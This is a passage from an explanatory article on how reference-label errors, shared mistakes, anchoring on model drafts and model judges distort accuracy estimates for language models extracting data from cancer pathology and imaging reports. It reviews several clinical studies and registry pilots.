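| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7% | 95.6% | 93.8% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that the bias is small. They suggest that a person and a language model work so differently that the two would share mistakes mainly because of outside factors, such as poor data, which would affect all the models similarly. Any other shared mistakes would be coincidental. If this is right, the bias would not change the models' ranking, although their scores would still be too high.

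The study's counts also give some reason to doubt that the remaining errors are only coincidences. If GPT-4o and the annotator made independent errors at their measured rates, they would both be wrong on seven or eight of the 4,232 values. Among the disputed values alone, where the two had given different answers, the physician found ten that both had wrong. Most were in two fields, the size of the whole tumour and the closest margin. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the idea that people and models tend to get the same fields wrong. In a field with only two possible values, two wrong answers are always the same, so they would not have been disputed and the physician would never have seen them.

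Checking the matches would have settled much of this. Under the 3/n rule, re-reading about 390 of them and finding no errors would show that fewer than 0.8% are wrong. That is only slightly more work than the physician had already done on the disputes.

The labels may also affect the scores of later models, because Balasubramanian and colleagues plan to use them to test newer models before upgrading their software. A better model that avoids the mistakes that both GPT-4o and the annotator made will be marked wrong each time, even though its answer is correct.

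### The contest between GPT-4o and the annotator

Shared mistakes lower the true accuracy of GPT-4o and the annotator equally, so they cannot explain the difference in accuracy. That difference is 30 values and depends entirely on the physician's verdicts. If the physician had sided with the annotator in 16 of the 184 verdicts that favored GPT-4o, the annotator would have scored higher. At least three features of the study could have influenced that many verdicts.

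The physician judged the disputes from the same text the models received, which software had converted from scans and stripped of personal details. The annotator had worked from the physical reports. If a tumour measured 12 mm and the software misread this as 17 mm, the annotator would have entered 12, GPT-4o would have returned 17, and the physician would have seen 17 in the text and ruled against the annotator. The conversion could also lose a handwritten note, and the removal of personal details could delete a clinical fact. The paper warns that the annotator may have lost points for correct answers in this way.

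As a partial remedy, the researchers automatically used the annotator's value as the label whenever the physician suspected a conversion error, either because the numbers were inconsistent or because the text was illegible. This happened in 23 of the 348 disputes. The rule only helps when the converted text looks wrong, and 17 mm is a plausible tumour size. It also counted the annotator as correct in all 23 cases without anyone checking the original reports. Excluding those values would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 96.7% and leave the annotator's at 95.4%.

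The fairer figure for GPT-4o depends on whether the reports are scanned or already digital. A hospital that has only scanned reports should count those 23 values, because it needs to know how accurate the whole process is, including the conversion. Someone with digital reports only needs to know how accurately the model extracts information from the text.

Unclear field definitions are another possible influence. The study's data dictionary did not specify whether tumour size meant the invasive cancer, the in situ cancer or both. It also did not say which section of the report to trust if two gave different sizes, how to enter "<1 mm", or which lymph nodes counted as "other" rather than axillary. The annotator had extracted the data earlier, for the Generations Study, whereas the models received field descriptions to which a prompt engineer had added clarifications and warnings about unusual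 cases. If the physician interpreted the fields as the prompt engineer did, the physician could have ruled against the annotator for following a different but reasonable interpretation. Balasubramanian and colleagues accept that ambiguous definitions probably caused some of the disagreements, but do not say that the ambiguity favoured either side.

The ambiguity did not always help GPT-4o. When a report did not mention comedo necrosis, a pattern of dead cells inside the ducts, GPT-4o often recorded it as absent instead of unspecified, a mistake the annotator did not make.

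The most avoidable problem is that the physician used GPT-4o as an assistant. A second copy of GPT-4o may well interpret an ambiguous sentence as the first did, and hiding the source of the values does not prevent this. Using an assistant from a different developer would have reduced the risk, and working without one would have removed it. The paper's discussion of limitations does not cover this problem.

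### Correcting a model's draft

In pre-annotation, the model fills in the form first and annotators then correct it. They read every report, so this looks safer than accepting matches unseen, but it risks anchoring. People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, as the second readers in English breast screening seem to have done.

Anchoring on language models is well documented for some kinds of work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found it among crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but does not establish whether specialists would be less affected. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool with which experts correct a model's assessments of bias in clinical trials. The software can count their corrections, but the count cannot show whether an expert left an answer unchanged out of agreement or deference.

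Pathologists who correct a model's draft can check each value, such as grade 3, against the report, which should help them catch wrong values. Missing values are probably harder to catch. If the draft leaves HER2 blank, the pathologist has to search the whole report, including any addendum, to discover that a value was missed.

The best evidence from pathology reports comes from Chow and colleagues, who collected it after a peer reviewer objected, in comments the journal published as *Review Reports*, that the model under evaluation had generated the initial labels. The team's two pathologists then relabelled all the reports, still starting from a model's draft, and also labelled 196 of them without one. The reviewer was satisfied in the second round of review.

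With the draft, the pathologists' kappa averaged 0.844 over 41 fields with fixed categories. To measure the draft's effect, the team compared kappas with and without it for each combination of pathologist, organ and field. They could calculate a difference for 93 combinations, and the mean difference was +0.015 and the median 0. Kappa was higher with the draft in 14, lower in 7 and unchanged in 72. Chow and colleagues conclude that the draft did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

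The result makes it unlikely that the annotators simply accepted every draft. Two annotators who did so would have agreed perfectly, and removing the draft would probably have made a much larger difference. The result is weaker evidence against modest anchoring, because a draft can only mislead annotators where it is wrong. The team's model matched 92% of the final labels, so perhaps 8% of its draft values were wrong. Suppose the pathologists left in an eighth of these errors that they would have avoided on a blank form. Then 1% of all labels would be wrong. Divided evenly among ten organs, the 196 reports give about 20 per combination, and the chance that none of 20 labels is affected is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Most combinations would therefore show no change, similar to the 77% that were unchanged in the actual results. Yet these wrong labels would add one percentage point to the model's score.

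Similar agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are equally correct. Suppose two pathologists answer a yes/no question for 200 reports. The table compares two invented outcomes.

| | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that only the first pathologist makes | 6 | 6 |
| Errors that only the second pathologist makes | 6 | 6 |
| Errors in the draft that both leave in | none | 6 |
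| Reports on which they agree | 188 | 188 |
| Wrong labels after perfect adjudication | 0 | 6 |

Raw agreement is 94% in both columns, and kappa would hardly differ. But with the draft, six wrong labels reach the final set, all identical to the model's answers. Chow and colleagues also checked whether the adjudicator had favoured one pathologist and found no sign of it, but that check cannot detect these errors because the adjudicator sees only disagreements.

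The team could test this more directly with data it already has, by scoring the model on the 196 reports twice, once against the labels made with the draft and once against those made without it. If the model scored clearly higher against the first set, the difference would estimate how much the draft had raised its score. The two sets are not fully independent, since the same pathologists made both and may have remembered some of the reports. Another option is to plant known mistakes in the drafts and count how many the annotators leave in.

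All the published results use the labels made with the draft. The first version of the labels also influenced the choice of model. In a trial run, gpt-oss-20b matched 94.3% of those first labels, Qwen3-30B-A3B 92.9% and Gemma 3 27B 89.8%. The team chose gpt-oss-20b for its accuracy and speed. If the first labels started as gpt-oss-20b's own output, as the reviewer's comment implies, its lead of 1.4 points over Qwen3 is doubtful. The choice may have been right anyway, because gpt-oss-20b was also two to three times faster. Its score fell to 92.0% against the new labels, but the team had also changed the number of runs, the fields and the method of averaging, so better labels may explain only part of the drop.

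Having annotators make their own judgement before they see the model's avoids most of the problem. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, used this order. The model's answers still helped annotators notice details they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. For pathology reports, the model would still help annotators find addenda and second specimens they had missed, but this order would save much less time because they would have to fill in the whole form themselves.

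### Models that judge other models

Some teams go further and let models do the grading, with people checking only a sample. Bui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data*, applied this to more than 6,100 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas and 510 from Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Their system has three stages:

1. Several language models each extract the values and give a reason for every one.
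2. Three other models compare each value and its reason with the report and judge whether the text supports it.
3. The system combines the values and the judgements into one final answer.

On the Cancer Genome Atlas reports, the judges gave the extracting models an average accuracy score of 84.9%. Pathologists then reviewed 138 randomly selected reports and gave much higher figures. In the table, "behaviour" means whether a tumour is benign, in situ or malignant.

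| Field | Score from the model judges | Agreement in the expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 84% | 100% |
| Histology | 88% | 99% |
| Site | 87% | 95% |
| Stage | 84% | 89% |

The gap could have arisen even if the judges were not too strict. Their scores are averages over all the extracting models, including the weaker ones. If the pathologists reviewed the final combined answers, those should be better than the average model's. The pathologists may also have been lenient if they saw each answer with a persuasive reason attached. Measuring the judges' accuracy would require checking a sample of their verdicts and counting the correct values they rejected and the wrong ones they approved.

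The expert figures are also fairly imprecise because they are based on 138 reports. The 89% for stage has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 93%, and the 100% for behaviour is compatible with an error rate of about 2%.

The judges agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.93. One judge could therefore probably replace another, but their agreement doesn't show that their verdicts are right. Two of the three, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, come from the same developer and could easily make the same mistakes. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus* took a suitably cautious approach to a similar problem.

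In a study where 11 models assessed expert statements on obesity treatment, the models were not counted as independent samples because several had related designs or overlapping training data.

In an interview with Allerton, Rasool, one of the system's developers, said that combining models reduces the risk of invented values and fragile errors. This is plausible for mistakes that only one model makes, since the others can outvote it, but combining models does not help with mistakes that most of them make. An earlier version of the system, described in *Employing Consensus-Based Reasoning with Locally Deployed LLMs for Enabling Structured Data Extraction* (2025), used a single judge. Expert agreement was already 98.5% for histology and 87.6% for stage, so going from one judge to three seems to have made little difference to these fields.

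### Sending only the models' disagreements to a clinician

A kidney biopsy study at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London gives a rare count of how often two models make the same mistake. In *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models*, Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues (2026) wanted to label 2,111 children's reports with very little of the clinicians' time. Two models small enough to run on a hospital laptop each extract nine fields, and the software sends reports with many disagreements between the models to a clinician, giving more weight to important fields such as the final diagnosis.

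The team tested this on 400 reports that people had already labelled, for a total of 3,600 values:

| Result | Values | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both models match the label | 2,304 | 64.0% |
| Both models give the same wrong value | 504 | 14.0% |
| Both models are wrong in different ways | 295 | 8.2% |
| Only Gemma 2 matches the label | 316 | 8.8% |
| Only Llama 3.2 matches the label | 181 | 5.0% |

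On the 1,711 unlabelled reports, the software can compare the models only with each other, so a clinician would have no reason to look at values on which the models agree (the first two rows). By these counts, 18% of such values (504 of 2,808) are wrong.

The real share is probably lower, because the team used a third model to judge whether two phrases meant the same thing, and this judge was wrong on 28 of 300 comparisons. It was also inconsistent, since it could accept two answers as equivalent to the label and still treat them as different from each other. Gemma's accuracy on the final diagnosis was 88.5% when the judge compared its answers directly with the labels, but 7.3% when calculated from the three-way comparison. The judge also belonged to the same family as Llama 3.2, and models tend to rate text from their own family more highly. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge both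 problems and restrict the workflow to research.

Three of the nine fields are yes/no questions that did not need the judge. For these fields, the published counts imply that about one in ten of the values the models agreed on was wrong. Larger models would make fewer mistakes, but ranking disagreements would still miss the mistakes the models share. Having the clinician also review a few randomly chosen agreements would at least show how common these shared mistakes are.

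### Auditing one model's labels with another

The slide-reading system in *One state, many questions* relies on labels that a model, gpt-6-luna, extracted from the written reports. The team used two safeguards. First, the model had to support each value with a word-for-word quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the report. Second, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from another company, extracted the same fields from 320 reports without using the first model's answers.

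The quotation check catches values backed by invented evidence, but it can miss misreadings. A model that missed the negation in "no lymphovascular invasion" could still pass by quoting only "lymphovascular invasion", since those words appear in the report.

The second extraction is a better test of interpretation. Where both models gave a value, kappa ranged from 0.78 for lymphocytic infiltrate (immune cells in and around the tumour) to 0.98 for invasion of nerves. These kappas leave out the findings that only one model recorded, which made up most of the disagreements. A missed finding does limited harm when the labels are used to test the slide-reading system, because the system gets no question about it, but a registry that used the same labels to count cases would undercount them.

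The audit compares two models, and no person reads the reports to establish which is right, so it does not estimate how often both make the same mistake. For example, both might label a finding from the patient's history as current. Using models from different companies makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out.

Systems trained on gpt-6-luna's labels are the most likely to benefit, because they could learn to repeat its mistakes. The advantage is probably small here, because a slide does not show how the pathologist worded the report. It could be much larger for a text extraction system trained on the same labels, because its input would include the wording that led to those mistakes.

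## Claims of human-level accuracy and decisions about use

Researchers who call an extraction system "human-level" have often used one annotator's values as the reference labels and scored both a second annotator and the system against them. If the system matches the first annotator about as often as the second annotator does, they conclude that it extracts information as well as a person.

One way to test a claim of human-level accuracy is to score both the system and a second annotator against the first annotator's labels. This comparison can be fair even if the first annotator makes mistakes, because independent label errors lower both scores without changing which is higher. But the system can wrongly score higher if it shares the first annotator's errors, and a careless second annotator sets a score that is easy to match.

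### The Strata study

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, ran this comparison on four sets of reports from two US academic hospitals. Three were breast, kidney and bone marrow pathology reports, and the fourth was prostate MRI reports. Strata is their free software library for adapting a small language model to a hospital's own reports.

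Medical students labelled the breast, kidney and prostate reports, and a haematologist labelled the bone marrow reports. The second annotator for each test set was a medical student trained for the task. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by continuing its training on part of the labelled data. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The second annotator and the models received the same written instructions.

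| | Breast | Kidney | Bone marrow | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | 294 | 72 | 218 | 130 |
| Raw agreement between annotators | 97.3% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Exact match, second annotator | 75.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Exact match, fine-tuned Llama | 91.5% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 91.5% |
| Exact match, GPT-4 | 84.0% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 93.1% |
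| Exact match, Llama before fine-tuning | 42.9% | 75.0% | 76.6% | 28.5% |

The breast annotators had the highest raw agreement and the lowest exact match. Annotators assigned up to 14 values to each breast report (four possible specimen sites, a diagnosis for each side and four cancer types for each side), but only two to each bone marrow report. Raw agreement seems to count each value separately, while a single difference prevents an exact match.

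Much of the model's 16-point lead on breast reports comes from the question about specimen sites. On this question, the second annotator differed from the first in 36 reports, while the fine-tuned model differed from the first in three. Liu and colleagues found that many of the human errors were lymph nodes left off the list of sites, often in long reports on several specimens. Without this question, the model's lead would be about 4 to 10 points. Including the lymph nodes more reliably is a real advantage, but it is a different skill from reading a difficult diagnosis correctly.

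Kappa for bone marrow is low partly because one finding was rare. One of the two questions was whether the report showed untreated myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood cancers, and the answer was yes in only 16 of the 193 applicable reports. The second annotator matched the first on 92.2% of the 193, but a program that always answered no would have matched the first annotator on 91.7%.

Liu and colleagues had expected disagreements between annotators to reflect ambiguous reports, but on review they attributed 39.4% to ambiguity and 48.7% to human error, averaged over the four datasets. The first annotator may have made some of these errors, which would make the corresponding reference labels wrong. On the breast reports, the annotators differed in 72 cases. If about half of these were human errors and the first annotator made half of those, roughly 18 reference records would contain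 a mistake. The fine-tuned model had only 25 mismatches, so that many reference errors could change its score considerably.

### Non-inferiority and its margin

Liu and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a system could be worse than a person by more than a chosen amount, called the margin. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the system's accuracy minus the person's. With a margin of 5 points, the system passes if the whole interval is above −5. A system that scores 2 points lower than the person passes if the interval runs from −4 to 0 and fails if it runs from −6 to 2. A system can therefore fail just because the test included too few reports to produce a narrow interval.

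The margin should be the largest loss of accuracy that users could accept. Liu and colleagues instead calculated it from the size of each test set, as the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. This is approximately

margin = 2.49 × *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of reports and *s* is the standard deviation of the second annotator's score per report. For the breast reports, *s* is √(0.755 × 0.245), or 0.43, which gives a margin of 6.2 points, close to the published 6.3. The other published margins are 5.9 points for bone marrow, 8.2 for prostate and 13.5 for kidney. (The formula gives about 11 for kidney.)

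Setting the margin this way makes the test most lenient on the smallest dataset. On the kidney reports, a model with a true exact-match accuracy of 70% would have counted as non-inferior to a person at 83.3%. The main result did not depend on this leniency, because the fine-tuned model scored higher than the second annotator on all four datasets. GPT-4 failed the non-inferiority test on the kidney reports (p = 0.09), but it matched 58 of 72 reports and the annotator matched 60, which is very weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse.

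Wrong labels can also make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If errors on a yes/no field are independent and a fraction *b* of the labels is correct, the measured difference between person and system is the true difference multiplied by 2*b* − 1. With 90% of labels correct, a system that is truly 6 points worse will appear only 4.8 points worse, which is within a 5-point margin. The same shrinkage would make it harder to show that one system is better than another.

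### Skill or shared habit

The fine-tuned model may have scored well partly because it had learned the first annotator's habits. Liu and colleagues describe one labelled set for each type of report, split at random into training, development and test parts, so the training and reference labels probably came from the same annotator or group. Written instructions leave many small decisions to the annotator, such as whether a tumour between two parts of the kidney belongs to one or both. The model had dozens of examples of how the first annotator made these decisions. If the second annotator made them differently but reasonably, that still counted as a human error.

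GPT-4's results are the best evidence against this objection. It was not trained on the first annotator's labels, yet it matched them on 84.0% of breast reports, 8.5 percentage points more than the second annotator did. The researchers had refined the instructions on development reports, which may have given GPT-4 some of the first annotator's conventions, but the second annotator worked from the same instructions. GPT-4 also led by 10 points on the prostate reports and by less than one point on the bone marrow reports, but it was slightly behind on the kidney reports.

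The fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 by 7.5 points on breast reports. Fine-tuning may have taught it the first annotator's labeling habits, or it may have taught it to do the task better. Scoring the model against the second annotator's labels would help to separate these explanations. The published counts imply that it would match those labels on between 67% and 84% of breast reports. The two annotators agreed on 75.5%, so a result clearly above that would mean that the model agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other, which habits learned from only one of them could hardly explain.

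A third reader could also settle the question directly by reading the breast reports on which the model and the second annotator differ (at most 97), without knowing which answer is the model's. The reader would still need a rule for ambiguous reports, and should not take it from the first annotator's labels.

The shared instructions can also contain mistakes that this kind of comparison will not reveal. The kidney instructions list oncocytoma as a cancer, although pathologists class it as benign. An annotator and a model that follow the instructions will both label it "cancer", and both will be marked correct.

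### Which human?

Liu and colleagues say that they compared models with the medical students who usually build research databases, and that their results do not imply equivalence to specialists. That is a sensible standard for their purpose. But UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging's *Finetuned LLMs Create Research Databases*, which announces the study, repeats the claim of "human-level accuracy" without mentioning that the humans were medical students.

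Other comparisons between models and people have given widely varying results. *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.91 for a model on Brazilian reports and 0.72 for a team of health researchers, which is not a demanding standard. Chen (2026) found human-level accuracy on yes/no items in notes about interstitial lung disease, but lower accuracy on items with more than two possible values. A claim of human-level accuracy that holds only for some fields should name those fields.

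*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the opposite problem, because the human score it reports seems too high. Physicians at five Korean hospitals extracted data on one group of breast cancer patients, and a language model extracted data on another. Four surgeons then checked 18 items for each of 50 patients per group. They found 83 errors in the model's 900 values and none in the physicians' 900. The physicians' perfect score is surprising because manual abstraction studies cited by Liu and colleagues report error rates of 0.7% to 20.8%. The surgeons may have been inclined to accept the physicians' entries.

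The surgeons also used different references for the two scores, checking the physicians' values against the full hospital record and the model's values against the extracted text it had received. If the extraction had lost a fact, the model could leave that value blank and still be scored as correct.

Kang and colleagues set a pass mark of 90%, and the model got 817 of 900 values right, or 90.8%. The 95% confidence interval for this accuracy is about 88.7% to 92.5%, and it would be wider if it allowed for errors that cluster in the same patient. The model's true accuracy could therefore be above or below the pass mark.

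### A verdict that changed with the labels

In *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology study in which correcting the labels reversed a conclusion. They tested five models on 300 German reports from University Hospital Basel. Two people coded each report independently. If they agreed, their answer became the label, and if not, a senior oncologist decided. The researchers scored the models and the coders against these labels, using a margin of 5 points chosen in advance.

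One task was to classify the response to treatment, such as whether the cancer had shrunk, stayed stable or grown. The coders' accuracy was 86.0%, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 78.3%. The difference was −7.7 points (90% confidence interval −11.6 to −3.8), so the model failed the test.

The coders had a built-in advantage, like the human annotator in the study by Balasubramanian and colleagues. They had agreed with each other on 76.2% of all reports, so their average accuracy could hardly have been below 76%.

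After the main analysis, two senior oncologists reviewed the cases where gpt-oss-120b's answers differed from the labels, without knowing the source of either answer. They upheld 50 of 64 labels on treatment response, and correcting the other 14 was enough for the model to pass.

Even if all 14 corrections favoured the model, its accuracy would have risen only to about 83%. That increase alone would probably not have been enough, because the confidence interval extends nearly four points below the estimated difference. The coders' accuracy must have fallen too, which suggests that both coders had given the same wrong answer in some of the 14 reports. Passweg and colleagues acknowledge that labels based on human agreement favour humans, and suggest using more than two coders.

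The oncologists reviewed only the mismatches, so their corrections could raise the model's score but never lower it. The matches they didn't review matter less for the comparison between the model and the coders than for the model's score. If the model and both coders all gave the same wrong answer, correcting it would lower all their scores equally. But corrections could still change the comparison in reports where the coders disagreed and the adjudicator chose the model's answer. The coders disagreed on about 24% of reports, so the oncologists would have needed to read at most about 70 more to check these cases.

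The reversal came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned, and the original result depended on labels that favoured the coders. The study therefore leaves open whether gpt-oss-120b is as good as a person at this task. The model agreed with each coder about as much as the coders agreed with each other, which is some evidence that its performance is close to a person's.

### Passing the test while missing metastases

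All five models passed the test on metastases, in which they had to determine whether cancer had spread to each relevant part of the body. The next table shows what this result covers. The error counts are approximate and were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and F1.

| | Missed, out of 193 metastases | False alarms, out of 2,441 clear sites | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders, on average | 17 | 27 | 98.4% |
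| gpt-oss-120b | 49 | 15 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | 98 | 95.7% |
| A program that always answers "absent" | 193 | 0 | 92.7% |

According to the original labels, gpt-oss-120b missed a quarter of the metastases, about three times as many as a coder, yet its accuracy was less than one point lower. Most sites had no metastasis, so the misses hardly affected overall accuracy. Even a program that never reported a metastasis would have been only 5.7 points behind the coders, just outside the margin.

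The oncologists' review rejected 16 of gpt-oss-120b's 64 mismatched labels on metastases, so the true number of misses may be lower. Passweg and colleagues describe their margin as a rough guide to whether a model deserves further development, not as a limit for clinical safety. Someone choosing a model for a particular use needs to see the two kinds of error reported separately. Llama 3.3 would be better for finding patients whose records a person will then check, and gpt-oss-120b for a list that nobody will check.

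### The Nebraska pilot

In October 2026, Nebraska Medicine, a US health system, explained why it had abandoned a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the tool's accuracy "topped out near 80%". The article's summary does not say what the figure was measured against, or whether it refers to single fields or whole cases.

Without those details, 80% could describe very different tools. If it is field accuracy and a case has 25 fields, the average case has five wrong values. If it is exact-match accuracy, the tool got every field right in four out of five cases. That is a higher share than the second annotator achieved on the Strata breast reports, though a registry case has many more fields. Some of the mismatches may also have been errors in the registry, as some were for MedGemma in the lung cancer study by Balaji and colleagues.

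Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe a similar accuracy, up to 84.3% on children's kidney biopsy reports, as "clinically useful" for a workflow in which clinicians review selected reports. Whether 80% is enough depends on what staff do with the output.

Nebraska's decision may well have been right. If a tool doesn't indicate which values are wrong, registrars have to check all of them against the report, which can take nearly as long as entering them. Gamble's *Inside Job* describes how the health system scores proposed AI projects on strategic fit, effect on safety, speed and financial return. Michael Hasselberg, its chief transformation and digital officer, told Gamble that back-office uses still have a "human in the loop" to deal with AI mistakes. The cost of these uses includes paying for that person's time.

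A registry can use an imperfect system if the system identifies the reports it handles reliably. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autocoding cancer* (2023) describes a classifier that attaches a confidence flag to every report. Registrars check only some of the reports above the confidence threshold and fully review those below it. At the time, 13 registries were using the classifier, and it was saving 46,000 hours of work a year. A tool with 80% overall accuracy could be valuable if it could pick out a quarter of the reports and get nearly all of those right.

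The cancer registry in British Columbia also took a tool into regular use, after a pilot from September to November 2022. According to BC Cancer's *How AI is rewriting the story of cancer research*, developers trained the tool on two years of data that registrars had validated, and analysed its errors. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), staff involved in the registry's projects advise defining the problem by the organisation's objectives and not by technical accuracy alone. For a tool like Nebraska's, the objective might be to save registrar hours without missing more cancers than the registry does now.

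### What an accuracy report should contain

People deciding whether to use a system need to know where the labels came from, how reliable they are and what kinds of mistakes the system makes. The table gives an example of this information for one field, axillary node status, in an invented test on 1,000 reports.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Origin of the labels | One registrar per report, using only the pathology report and no model draft; the system had no training on this registrar's labels |
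| Agreement on this field | 200 reports read twice; agreement 0.97 on "negative", 0.93 on "positive" and 0.50 on "suspicious" |
| Score before correction | 94.0% (95% interval 92.4% to 95.3%) |
| Mismatches by class | 60 in total: 25 annotation errors, 5 multi-label errors, 10 attribute-qualification errors and 20 model failures |
| Audit of the matches | 2 wrong labels in a random 200 of the 940 matches |
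| Estimated label error rate | 3.4% (range 2.8% to 5.9%) |
| Score after correction | 95.6% (range 93.1% to 96.2%) |
| Clinical weight | 8 positive nodes recorded as negative, 3 negative nodes recorded as positive, 24 lesser errors |

The system was right in the 25 mismatches caused by annotation errors, so correcting only the mismatches would give an accuracy of 96.5%. The audit suggests that the system and the label are both wrong in about nine of the 940 matches, which lowers the estimate to 95.6%. In the last column, the ranges for label errors and the corrected score account only for sampling error in the audit of matches. They would be wider if they also accounted for the sampling of the 1,000 reports.

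Agreement has to be measured separately for each extracted field. On English reports about soft-tissue tumours, the annotators recruited by Spaanderman and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.88 for necrosis (dead tissue) but only 0.64 for invasion of the fascia, the connective tissue around muscles. A team with only one annotator can at least measure that person's consistency. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the annotator labelled the records again after two months without seeing the first set of labels. Relabelling can detect slips and changes of mind, but an annotator who misunderstands a rule will probably make the same mistake both times.

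The audit should include labels that nobody had reason to doubt. *Who labels best?*, a study of scan reports on blood clots in the lungs, describes a check of 400 values chosen at random from those the researchers had initially accepted. The check found no errors, so by the 3/n rule the error rate for such values is plausibly no higher than 0.75%. With labels this reliable, wrong labels are very unlikely to explain a difference of several percentage points between two systems.

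Anyone who sets a pass mark should do so before the test and apply it to the lower end of the interval. In the invented example, the system would pass at 90% but not at 95%, although its corrected score is above 95%. The pass mark should also cover important subgroups. Kang and colleagues' model passed at 90.8% overall but failed to combine the records properly for 122 of the 260 patients who had had more than one operation, which a hospital that treats many such patients would need to know.

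How much an error matters clinically depends on how people will use the data. Recording a positive node as negative could place a patient in the wrong group in a study of treatment, while confusing two types of specimen might not affect the study. A single weighted score would hide these judgements, so an evaluation should give the number of errors of each kind and let users apply their own weights. According to the labels in the Basel study, 22% to 30% of the reports that the models classified as showing cancer growth did not show it, compared with 3% for the coders. In research on how long a treatment keeps cancer from growing, each of those errors could make the treatment appear to work for less time than it did.
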